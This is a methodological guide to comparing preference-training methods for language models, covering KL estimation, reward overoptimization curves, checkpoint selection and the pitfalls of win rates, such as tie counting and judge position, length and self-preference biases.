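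*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) tests several estimators on a GPT-2 model trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each estimate, using 512 prompts.

| Estimator | One response per prompt | Ten responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard average | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
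| Exact KL at each token, summed | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |
| Standard average plus (π_ref/π − 1) | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |

The estimator in the second row also samples responses, but at each position it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary. It can't be negative, and it adds little computation. The third estimator, which many RLHF libraries offer, can't be negative either. It becomes unstable when the policy occasionally generates text that is far more likely under the reference, because the ratio π_ref/π is then very large.

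For this task, one response per prompt was enough to place a checkpoint on a curve. Estimates from longer responses will usually vary more, so a study should report the uncertainty of its own estimates.

### The KL of best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling has no trained policy whose probabilities a researcher could look up. Papers use a formula instead:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The standard formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference model, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so best-of-n covers only the low end of the KL range in most plots.

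*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal et al., 2024) proved that the formula for best-of-n's KL divergence from the reference model, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two possible responses, each with probability 0.5. Best-of-16 almost always returns the better one, so its divergence is about log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, and no larger n can push it above log 2. The formula gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and keeps growing as n increases.

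The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. If no response to a prompt has a probability above 0.00001, the error for n = 16 is under 0.005 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for open-ended writing but can be badly wrong for one-word answers or stock refusals. For those cases, Beirami and colleagues give a better estimator that uses the selected response's probability under the reference model.

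### Drawing and comparing the curves

1. Save at least five checkpoints per run. In the PPO experiments described below, KL without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so evenly spaced checkpoints are evenly spaced in √KL.
2. Run each arm at several values of β or the KL coefficient, because a single run may cover only a narrow range of distances.
3. Sample a response to each validation prompt at temperature 1 and estimate the KL.
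4. Generate responses with the settings that users would get, and have a judge compare them with the SFT model's.
5. Plot win rate against √KL, with one curve per arm and a separate mark for each seed.
6. Compare arms only where their curves overlap, and report each arm's best point as well.

Checkpoints from different methods rarely have the same KL, so step 6 needs interpolation. In the example, PPO's win rate at 3.5 nats is 59%. DPO has checkpoints at 2 and 5 nats, and interpolating linearly in √KL between them gives a win rate of about 55% at 3.5 nats. PPO has no checkpoint beyond 5 nats, so extending its curve past that point would be guesswork.

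### The IMDb experiment

The original DPO paper has an early example of this design, using a task simple enough for the true reward to be known. Rafailov and colleagues gave a GPT-2 Large model the first two to eight tokens of an IMDb film review to continue with positive sentiment. A ready-made sentiment classifier served as the true reward.

After SFT on IMDb reviews, the model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. The classifier ranked them, which gave six preference pairs per opening, or 150,000 in total. The arms were:

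- DPO, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5
- PPO with a reward model trained on the pairs, at target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12
- PPO with the classifier itself as the reward, in both a library version and a version the researchers had tuned
- continued SFT on the chosen responses
- unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, without DPO's weighting

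The researchers did 22 runs and, every 100 steps until convergence, measured the average true reward and the sequence-level KL from the reference model on test prompts. DPO had the highest reward at every KL, higher even than the PPO runs that trained on the true reward.

We learn more about PPO than about DPO from that last result. The PPO arm optimized the true reward with a KL penalty, which is what the plot measures, so no other arm could have beaten it if the optimization had worked perfectly. It didn't use a learned reward model, so a poor one can't explain the result. The PPO runs must have failed to fully optimize their objective, which is consistent with the later evidence on how much PPO gains from tuning. The task also suited offline DPO, since all the stored responses came from the reference model and the labels contained no noise.

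### Simulating the true reward

Most tasks have no classifier that defines success, and asking people to judge every checkpoint is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model, much like the golden preference model of Tang and colleagues. They trained a smaller proxy reward model on the gold model's labels, then trained the policy against the proxy. The gold model defines true reward in this simulation, so scoring every checkpoint with it shows whether true reward is still rising.

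Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They generated 100,000 comparisons and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with either PPO or best-of-n. Writing d for √KL, they found that the gold score R followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient). Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for PPO. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, PPO's gold score peaks at 1.36, at a KL of 7.4. By a KL of 25 it has fallen to 0.98, slightly below its value of 1.00 at a KL of 1.

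Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula is less secure because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be accurate near the start of training.

Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed close to chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training for four epochs instead of one didn't. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy.

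Gao and colleagues found that changing PPO's KL penalty did not change the curve of gold score against KL. A stronger penalty only stopped the policy at an earlier point on the curve, much as ending the run sooner would have. If that holds generally, checkpoints from one long run can replace several runs with different penalties. They warn that the result may depend on their hyperparameters, which is a reason to vary the penalty anyway.

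A gold model has its own errors, and a proxy with a similar architecture may share some of them. The simulation can't detect overoptimization of those shared errors, so it probably understates how much overoptimization human judges would find.

### Overoptimization in DPO

DPO can over-optimize even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar method with a hinge loss). They tried seven values of β for each method and evaluated four intermediate checkpoints as well as the final one. In place of a gold score, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the ones in the dataset.

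For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. With a weak KL constraint, most runs peaked after only a quarter of an epoch, so a study that saved only the final model would have missed these peaks. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost at once, while the largest model was more resistant. IPO led to less overoptimization than the other two losses.

The formula for PPO also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL fitted about as well as the formula, so the data are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall as KL increases than that they follow this particular formula.

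The cause may differ from PPO's, since offline DPO can shift probability onto responses outside its data without ever sampling them.

### How the best distance depends on the data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They asked how far a policy can usefully move when its reward model has learned from M comparisons. In a simplified model where true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they proved that the gain from a KL budget of K can't exceed

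σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further can't raise this ceiling, and a policy that keeps chasing the proxy risks losing quality.

In their experiments, they varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score best-of-n reached at each value. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The exact form is therefore uncertain, but the gains from increasing M clearly diminish as M grows.

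The useful KL budget therefore grows with log M, so quadrupling the data adds about 1.4 nats (log 4). Arms trained on different amounts of data should peak at different distances from the reference model, so a data-size curve should compare each arm's best checkpoint rather than checkpoints at one fixed KL. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and reweighted samples and did not train any policies. PPO needs more KL for the same gain, so the 1.4-nat figure is unlikely to apply directly to PPO.

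### Adding a ceiling to the plot

A curve for one arm can look good only because the other arms are worse. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show how to calculate the highest reward any policy could reach at each KL, before any training. For each prompt, the researcher samples n responses from the reference model, scores them, and gives response i a weight wᵢ proportional to exp(rᵢ/λ). Then

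reward = Σ wᵢrᵢ and KL = Σ wᵢ log(n wᵢ)

A large λ makes the weights nearly equal and the KL close to zero. Lowering λ shifts weight to the best responses and traces the ceiling. About 1,000 samples per prompt were enough in their tests, but the KL estimate cannot exceed log n, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples.

On summarization and safety tasks, best-of-n came close to the ceiling, while the best PPO, GRPO and DPO runs from a large hyperparameter search were well below the ceiling at every KL. For PPO and GRPO, the gap is the reward lost to imperfect optimization. DPO was not trained on the reward model used for scoring, so part of its gap may come from differences between that model and DPO's implicit reward.

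The ceiling applies to whichever reward the researcher uses for scoring. If that reward is a proxy, an arm close to the ceiling may just be better at exploiting the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n but eventually reached a higher gold score.

### What KL leaves out

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much optimization different methods have done. A policy's KL can rise through changes that don't affect quality, such as preferring one synonym to another, while a small, well-aimed change can improve quality a lot and add little KL. So "PPO is better at 5 nats" means that PPO reached higher quality at that distance from the reference model, not that both arms had been optimized equally hard. A team that cares only about quality should compare the arms' best checkpoints.

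The direction of the divergence matters too. KL(π ‖ π_ref) averages over the policy's responses, and KL(π_ref ‖ π) averages over the reference's. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for best-of-n in both directions. For n = 16, the bounds are 1.8 nats for KL(π ‖ π_ref) and n − 1 − log n = 12.2 nats for KL(π_ref ‖ π). The second is larger because best-of-16 almost never returns responses that the reference often writes. KL(π_ref ‖ π) is therefore much more sensitive to lost variety, but few papers report it.

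KL also adds up over tokens. If two policies each differ from the reference by 0.02 nats per token, one that writes 200 tokens has a KL of 4 nats and one that writes 400 has a KL of 8. When an arm learns to write longer answers, some of its extra KL comes from length alone, so average answer length should be reported with every point on the curve.

A low KL does not rule out exploitation of the reward model's errors either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when these errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, a policy can get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL from the reference. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives one response a score of 10,000, and the reference writes it with probability e⁻²⁰. Raising that probability to 0.001 adds about 0.012 nats to the KL and 10 to the average reward,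 while the other 99.9% of responses are distributed as before. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, limiting KL does work.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO got worse while its logged KL was still below 0.01. The logged KL may be an average per token, in which case 0.007 would be about 2 nats for a 300-token answer. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. That sample is small, but the decline continued. By the end of training, 141 answers in a larger set of 320 had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

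### Picking a checkpoint without the test judge

The checkpoint is one more setting to choose before the final test, but the signals that training produces for free are poor guides.

The proxy reward can rise while quality falls, as it did in the legal model. DPO's loss on held-out pairs is also an unreliable measure of quality. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not have the best win rate, and that higher losses tended to go with better win rates. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate.

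Evidence on the chosen response's log-probability is mixed. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations and found that checking whether the chosen responses had become more likely than under the reference was more informative than checking the margin or the accuracy. In the Reddit experiments, though, win rates at first improved as the chosen responses became less likely, and fell only later. The tasks may explain the difference, since an agent often has to produce one particular action, while a good summary can take many forms. A sharp fall in the log-probability is a reason to inspect a run, but the log-probability isn't a reliable way to choose a checkpoint.

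The remaining option is to generate responses to separate prompts and judge them. *PragReST* (2026) describes a careful version for GRPO. The researchers drew a fixed set of new examples, removed any that appeared in the training data, scored every checkpoint on the rest and kept the one with the highest accuracy. They used the training reward as the score. This is reasonable when the reward checks correctness reliably, but a learned reward model would tend to favor an overoptimized checkpoint.

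In the example study, the researchers can choose checkpoints using the 500 validation prompts and a second judge, different from both the test judge and the reward model. Separate prompts reduce the risk of picking a checkpoint that scores well by chance on the test prompts, but if the test judge also scored the validation outputs, the researchers could still pick a checkpoint tuned to that judge's preferences. Each arm has the same number of candidate checkpoints and the same search budget. The researchers average the validation win rate over the three seeds at each step and pick the step with the highest average. If two steps are too close to separate, they take the one with the lower KL.

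To compare runs at equal KL, the researchers fix a KL value, such as 5 nats, before looking at any test results. They take the checkpoint closest to that value from each run, which doesn't require a judge. The test judge then scores two checkpoints per run, the best on validation and the one closest to the fixed KL value.

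## Measuring win rates

Studies usually use win rates to measure which arm writes better responses. Two models answer the same test prompts, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to the other's. The result depends on how the researchers count ties and on their choice of opponent, prompts, sampling temperature, judge, judging instructions and order of presentation. Any of these can change a win rate by more than the gap between two good methods.

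### Three ways to count ties

Suppose a model has W wins, L losses and T ties. Papers report at least three different figures as its win rate:

- ties reported separately: W / (W + L + T)
- ties counted as half a win: (W + T/2) / (W + L + T)
- ties dropped: W / (W + L)

All models in the human study in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* went through SFT and then DPO on a large general dataset. The "examples" model also had 2,800 expert-approved responses in its SFT data. The "examples and pairs" model had those responses plus 5,400 expert preference pairs in its DPO data. Three experts compared the two models on 150 prompts, giving 450 judgements. They preferred the examples-and-pairs model 126 times and the examples model 94 times, and had no preference 230 times.

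The examples-and-pairs model has a win rate of 28.0% with ties reported separately, 53.6% with ties counted as half wins, and 57.3% with ties dropped. A reader who saw only the 28.0% might think the model lost more comparisons than it won.

Dropping ties can make a tiny difference look large. A model with 2 wins, 1 loss and 97 ties has a win rate of 67% if ties are dropped, but 50.5% if each tie counts as half a win. Counting ties as half is the safer default, but a paper should also report all three counts so that readers can calculate whichever figure they need. Separating ties where both answers are good from ties where both fail also helps. In this study, experts found both answers similarly good in 164 of the 230 ties and found that both had failed in the other 66.

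### The opponent

*A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment* (Tan, 2025) compares SFT, DPO and a new loss called SPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios instead of increasing the gap without limit. GPT-4 judged every pairing.

| Base model | SPO against SFT | DPO against SFT | SPO against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.2% | 91.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.7% | 91.5% | 53.7% |

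Almost all of the margin in SPO's 95% win rate comes from preference training in general, since DPO gets 92% against the same opponent. Only the last column shows what SPO itself adds. Even those figures are hard to interpret, because Tan doesn't report the number of test prompts, the order of the answers or the rule for ties.

A weak opponent also makes differences between models harder to detect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, improving a model's reward by 0.2 raises its win rate from 50% to 55% against an equal opponent. Against an opponent it already beats 95% of the time, the same improvement adds only 0.9 percentage points. A much stronger opponent causes the same problem, with win rates near 0%.

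A reader cannot reliably infer the win rate between two methods from their win rates against a third. On Qwen, the odds of beating SFT are 19.6 to 1 for SPO and 11.0 to 1 for DPO. From these odds, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that SPO will beat DPO 64% of the time, but the measured rate was 56.5%. On Llama, the predicted rate is 58% and the measured rate was 53.7%.

### Why indirect comparisons can disagree

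In the expert study, the direct and indirect comparisons even seem to give opposite results. The table below shows the counts, converted back from the published percentages.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | No preference | Ties separate | Ties as half | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples against baseline | 231 | 65 | 154 | 51.3% | 68.4% | 78.0% |
| Examples and pairs against baseline | 205 | 57 | 186 | 45.8% | 66.5% | 78.2% |
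| Examples and pairs against examples | 126 | 94 | 230 | 28.0% | 53.6% | 57.3% |

Adding the preference pairs appears to lower the win rate against the baseline by 5.5 points, yet the model trained with the pairs beats the model trained without them head to head. Part of this conflict comes from how ties are treated. The deficit shrinks to 1.9 points when each tie counts as half a win and disappears when ties are dropped.

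The rest needs no inconsistency from the judges. Suppose a judge ranks the answers of models S and D and a baseline on 100 prompts:

| Number of prompts | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | D | S | Baseline |
| 40 | S | Baseline | D |

Suppose model S beats the baseline on all 100 prompts, while model D beats it on only 60 but also beats S on those 60. Comparing each model with the baseline doesn't show that D gave better answers than S on those 60 prompts, because both models' answers count as wins. It does show that D failed on the other 40.

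Something similar may have happened in the expert study. For two of the three experts, the examples model had adequately handled most of the prompts on which both the baseline and the examples-and-pairs model failed. For the third expert, though, the examples model had also failed on 81% of these prompts. Chance is another possible explanation, since the head-to-head lead was not statistically significant when the researchers took a majority vote on each prompt (p = 0.17).

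Judges can also be inconsistent. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in which a model judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A on the same prompt. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, cycles occurred on 4% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, cycles occurred on 21–23% of prompts regardless of the gap in quality.

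The GPT-4 Turbo cycles disappeared when results were averaged over all prompts, but rankings still depended on the opponent. When the researchers ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the fixed opponent, only a fifth of the models kept the same rank every time. They propose comparing every pair of models in a round-robin tournament and estimating each model's strength with a Bradley-Terry fit. After adjusting for length, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.964 with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, slightly higher than the 0.950 from a fixed opponent. A round-robin takes 190 pairings for a leaderboard of 20 models but only six for a study with four arms.

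The head-to-head result should count most in deciding which of two arms is better. Comparisons with the SFT model are still useful because they show how often each arm improves on its starting point.

### Prompts and sampling temperature

One model's win rate against another can vary widely with the prompts used. In the expert study, each of three teams wrote 50 of the test prompts. The examples model beat the baseline in 80% of judgements on one team's prompts, 41% on another's and 33% on the third's. An average over a mixed test set therefore depends on the proportion of each type of prompt, and studies should report results by type whenever the types are known.

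Test prompts should also not overlap with the training data of any arm. The teams wrote their 150 test prompts after finishing the training data, then searched for overlaps and found six that closely rephrased a training prompt. They calculated that removing these six could lower a model's win rate by two points at most. This check takes little time and is worth copying.

Sampling temperature can affect win rates more than the training method does. Rafailov and colleagues had people compare a PPO model with itself, using summaries sampled at temperature 1 and at temperature 0, where the model always outputs the most likely next token. People preferred the temperature-1 summaries only 17% of the time. In the same paper, with GPT-4 as the judge and both models at temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's did so 57% of the time. As the temperature rose,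 PPO's performance fell to the level of the base model, while DPO's fell much less. The measured advantage of DPO could therefore be four points or far more, depending on the sampling temperature.

Many studies use the same sampling settings for every arm. *RainbowPO* (2024), for example, generated all its AlpacaEval answers at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.1, which restricts sampling to the few most likely tokens. Sharing settings is sensible if users will get those settings too. Otherwise, each arm's temperature should be tuned on the validation prompts, like any other hyperparameter.

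### Checking a model judge against people

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so most studies use a language model as the judge. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could replace human judges on Reddit summaries, always comparing against summaries from PPO at temperature 0. They used two prompts. In the simple prompt, they asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the important points, and in the concise prompt, they also asked which was shorter and to the point.

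| | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, human judges | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple instructions | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise instructions | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4 (concise) agrees with a person | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Two people agree | 65% | – | 87% |

Changing only the instructions given to GPT-4 as the judge changed whether DPO beat PPO. With the simple version, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and DPO lost. "Direct Preference Optimization" uses the concise version for its main results because its win rates were closer to the human ones. This is a reasonable way to calibrate a judge, but only if researchers choose the instructions before the final comparison. Otherwise, they could try several versions on the test set and keep the one that favours their preferred method.

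Agreement rates can make a model judge look better than it is when people mostly prefer one option. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, and papers often cite this as proof that a model judge is good enough. In the last column, however, people chose the temperature-0 summary 83% of the time, so a judge that always picked temperature 0 without reading anything would agree with them equally often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by rescaling agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. From the figures in the table, kappa is about 0.33 for the DPO comparison and 0.40 for the temperature comparison, so GPT-4 did only slightly better on the temperature comparison, the apparently easy task.

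A judge can also agree with people often and still get the win rate wrong. For SFT, GPT-4 agreed with people 79% of the time, but the win rate it gave SFT was 11 points below the human one because its errors mostly went in one direction. A validation study should therefore report both the judge's win rate and the human one for every pair of arms, as well as how often the judge and people agree.

More recent evidence on whether model judges agree with people is mixed. Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, compared SFT, DPO, ORPO and their own method, COALA, which trains a small network on top of a frozen language model. GPT-4o compared each method's answers with GPT-4's, and 107 people took part in a double-blind survey. On educational dialogues, GPT-4o and the survey both ranked COALA first and DPO second. But ORPO's length-adjusted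 scores from GPT-4o were 8 to 13 points higher than SFT's on all three language models in the comparison, while people slightly preferred SFT.

The sizes of these gaps aren't comparable, even though the paper calls both win rates. The human percentages for the four methods add up to 100, so they look like shares of a four-way choice, where the average is 25%. DPO's 28.8% in the survey is therefore a fairly good result, whereas 28.8% against a single opponent would be a clear loss.

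Human judgments are an imperfect standard too. The three experts in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* had helped write the criteria they were applying, yet their agreement on individual prompts was low, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges) of 0.14 overall and 0.04 when they compared the two closest models. All three still favoured the same models on average. A human check needs several people to judge the same answers, because whether 65% agreement with a model judge is good or bad depends on how often people agree with each other.

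### Position bias

Model judges often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Suppose a judge would prefer the new model's answer on 70% of prompts if it considered only quality, but on a random 30% of prompts it picks whichever answer comes first. The new model's win rate is then 0.7 × 70% + 30% = 79% if its answer always comes first, and 49% if it always comes second.

Randomizing the order of the responses gives a win rate of 64%. This treats both models equally, but the rate is still too close to 50% because choices driven by position favor each model about half the time. Judging every pair in both orders gives the same 64% on average and also shows which prompts made the judge change its answer when the order changed. A study can count those prompts as ties and report how many there were.

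Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that averaging over both response orders, instead of using a single random order, reduced GPT-4 Turbo's cyclic preferences by 17–44%. Averaging didn't help GPT-3.5 Turbo, because its position bias left few real preferences to recover. When it compared three models in pairs, it showed position bias in at least one of the three comparisons on over 96% of prompts.

Some popular fixes had side effects. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles, and letting it declare ties made both problems worse. A checklist of criteria helped slightly. These judges are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how biased a current model is. Anyone can measure a new judge's position bias by swapping the order of the answers on a few hundred validation prompts.

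### Length bias and how AlpacaEval corrects for it

Judges also tend to favour longer answers, and the same bias can enter during training. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng et al., 2023) scored 4,000 answers from an SFT model with a reward model trained on human preferences and found that scores rose strongly with length. PPO can therefore increase its reward by producing longer answers. If the judge has the same bias, this also raises PPO's win rate.

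Prompting a model to give shorter or longer answers can greatly change its win rate on AlpacaEval, which has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the baseline. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) reports how GPT-4 Turbo scored against its own standard answers when prompted to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its win rate was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one.

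Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(m beats b on prompt x) = σ( θₘ − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) γₓ )

Here m is the model under test and b is the fixed opponent. The θ terms measure each model's general strength. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much length affects the judge. The tanh function levels off, so going from 300 words to 600 matters more than going from 2,000 to 2,300. The last term accounts for prompts that are unusually hard for the opponent. In it, γₓ is the difficulty of prompt x, and the ψ terms measure each model's sensitivity to that difficulty.

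After fitting the regression, the method sets the length term to zero, recalculates the win probability for every prompt and averages the results. Suppose θₘ − θ_b is −0.2, φ is 0.8, the new model's answer is one standard deviation longer and the prompt term is zero. The regression predicts a 60% chance that the new model wins. Without the length term, that chance falls below half, to σ(−0.2) = 45%.

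Length control narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates across concise and detailed answers to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, it also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. Even with a high correlation across a wide range of models, the benchmark may be unable to separate two arms trained from the same checkpoint, which are usually much closer together.

The length correction can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only the good ones that were about as long as the opponent's. The regression attributed the losses to the short answers' length, so the win rate rose from 3.7% uncorrected to 25.9% length-controlled. A penalty on large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

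Equal length may also be the wrong target. In the expert study, the baseline wrote 152 words on average, the examples model 340, and the examples-and-pairs model 335. Longer answers tended to win against the baseline, but the experts' criteria also included context and explanation, which take space. Adjusting for length would have removed some real improvement along with any bias. The two trained models' answers had almost the same average length, so length is much less likely to explain the difference between them.

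### When length control changes the ranking

Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with SimPO in *AlphaPO*. SimPO is a related loss that has no reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. They built the preference pairs by sampling five answers per prompt and ranking them with one of two public reward models, PairRM or ArmoRM. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Arena-Hard also uses a fixed opponent and a model judge, and the paper reports its results without length control.

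| Ranking model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | DPO | 36.8 | 39.2 | 34.1 |
| PairRM | SimPO | 36.9 | 42.1 | 32.8 |
| ArmoRM | DPO | 45.6 | 47.2 | 35.5 |
| ArmoRM | SimPO | 46.5 | 51.7 | 35.4 |

With PairRM data, SimPO's win rate is 0.1 points higher than DPO's before length control and 2.9 points higher after it, but 1.3 points lower on Arena-Hard. Depending on the metric, a paper could truthfully report a tie, a win for SimPO or a win for DPO from the same two models. With ArmoRM data, SimPO's lead grows from 0.9 to 4.5 points under length control and disappears on Arena-Hard.

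Length bias is probably part of the explanation, since SimPO does best on the only measure that corrects for it. But Arena-Hard also has different prompts, and a 1.3-point gap may be due to chance. Tuning could also favour SimPO on AlpacaEval 2. Gupta and colleagues describe the usual practice as adjusting SimPO's learning rate and two other settings to maximize win rates on benchmarks such as this one.

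### Judges that favour their own style

A model judge may prefer answers that resemble its own. Dubois and colleagues ran a small test in which three model judges compared the same answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Each row of the table gives one judge's win rates for four models.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
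| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

Mistral Large scored its own answers 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo scored them. But it also scored the other three models an average of 6.9 points higher, so only about 6 points look like self-preference. The rest could come from Mistral Large rating GPT-4 Turbo's answers lower, or from GPT-4 Turbo favouring its own answers. All three judges, which are now old models, ranked the four models in the same order.

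In a comparison of training methods, the greater danger is using a judge that also labelled the training data. If GPT-4 chose the preferred responses, the method that learned those labels best has learned GPT-4's preferences, including its biases, and will score higher for it when GPT-4 is the test judge. SFT on responses written by the judge model raises the same concern. A test judge from another model family reduces the problem, though both families may well favour long answers and tidy lists. A reward model used as the judge carries a similar risk when it is related to the one used in training.

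### Is win rate the right measure?

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) argues that win rate is the only measure of a model's performance that follows from preference data alone. Preference data consist of prompts, pairs of responses and the response a judge chose from each pair.

1. With a single prompt, a single response from the model and a single response from the opponent, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's response.
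2. Every case must count in proportion to how often it occurs. If a model gives one kind of response 70% of the time and another kind 30% of the time, its score must be 0.7 times the score for one plus 0.3 times the score for the other. The same applies to mixtures of prompts and to mixtures of opponents.

Any model is a mixture of single responses, and the same is true of the prompts and the opponent. The requirement about mixtures therefore turns the score into a weighted average of single cases, and in each single case the score is some increasing function h of the preference probability. The only possible score is

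E[ h( P(y preferred to y₀ | x) ) ]

where the average runs over prompts x, the model's responses y and the opponent's responses y₀. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

The result rules out several popular substitutes for win rate. A DPO model's accuracy on stored pairs of responses doesn't reflect how often the model would write those responses. DPO's loss is also a poor substitute because it can improve while the win rate falls, which adds a theoretical reason not to choose checkpoints by loss.

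The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's subtitle, "Everything should be understood through win rate", because it allows h to be any increasing function of the win probability, and different choices of h can rank models differently. Suppose the judge prefers model A to the opponent with probability 0.6 on every prompt, and prefers model B with probability 0.99 on half the prompts and 0.15 on the rest. A has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% to 57%. If h is the log-odds, B averages 1.43 and A averages 0.41. Zhang and Ranganath show that average reward corresponds to this log-odds version when preferences follow Bradley-Terry, so even with a perfect reward model, average reward and win rate could rank the models differently.

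The theorem also assumes fixed prompts and a fixed opponent, although changing either can change the ranking. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under Bradley-Terry, one policy is the best against every opponent. But experiments compare imperfect policies, and the example with models S and D shows that the ranking of such policies can depend on the opponent.

Someone who cares about worst cases or diversity has good reason to reject the requirement about mixtures. Under that requirement, a model that gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand responses loses at most 0.1 percentage points, however bad the answer is. It also gives no credit for variety. A score based on preferences also inherits their flaws, such as a liking for confident errors.

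The framework is still useful for checking results. Suppose both responses in every preference pair come from the starting model, and let a(y) be the probability that response y beats another random response from that model. Zhang and Ranganath prove that perfect SFT on the chosen responses would have a win rate against the starting model of

0.5 + 2 Var[a(y)]

with the variance averaged over prompts. If the judge ranks all responses strictly and without noise, a(y) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12 and the win rate is 67%. If all the responses are equally good, it is 50%. A continued-SFT arm that wins 80% of the time has therefore probably learned from responses better than its own, and researchers should check where the chosen responses came from.

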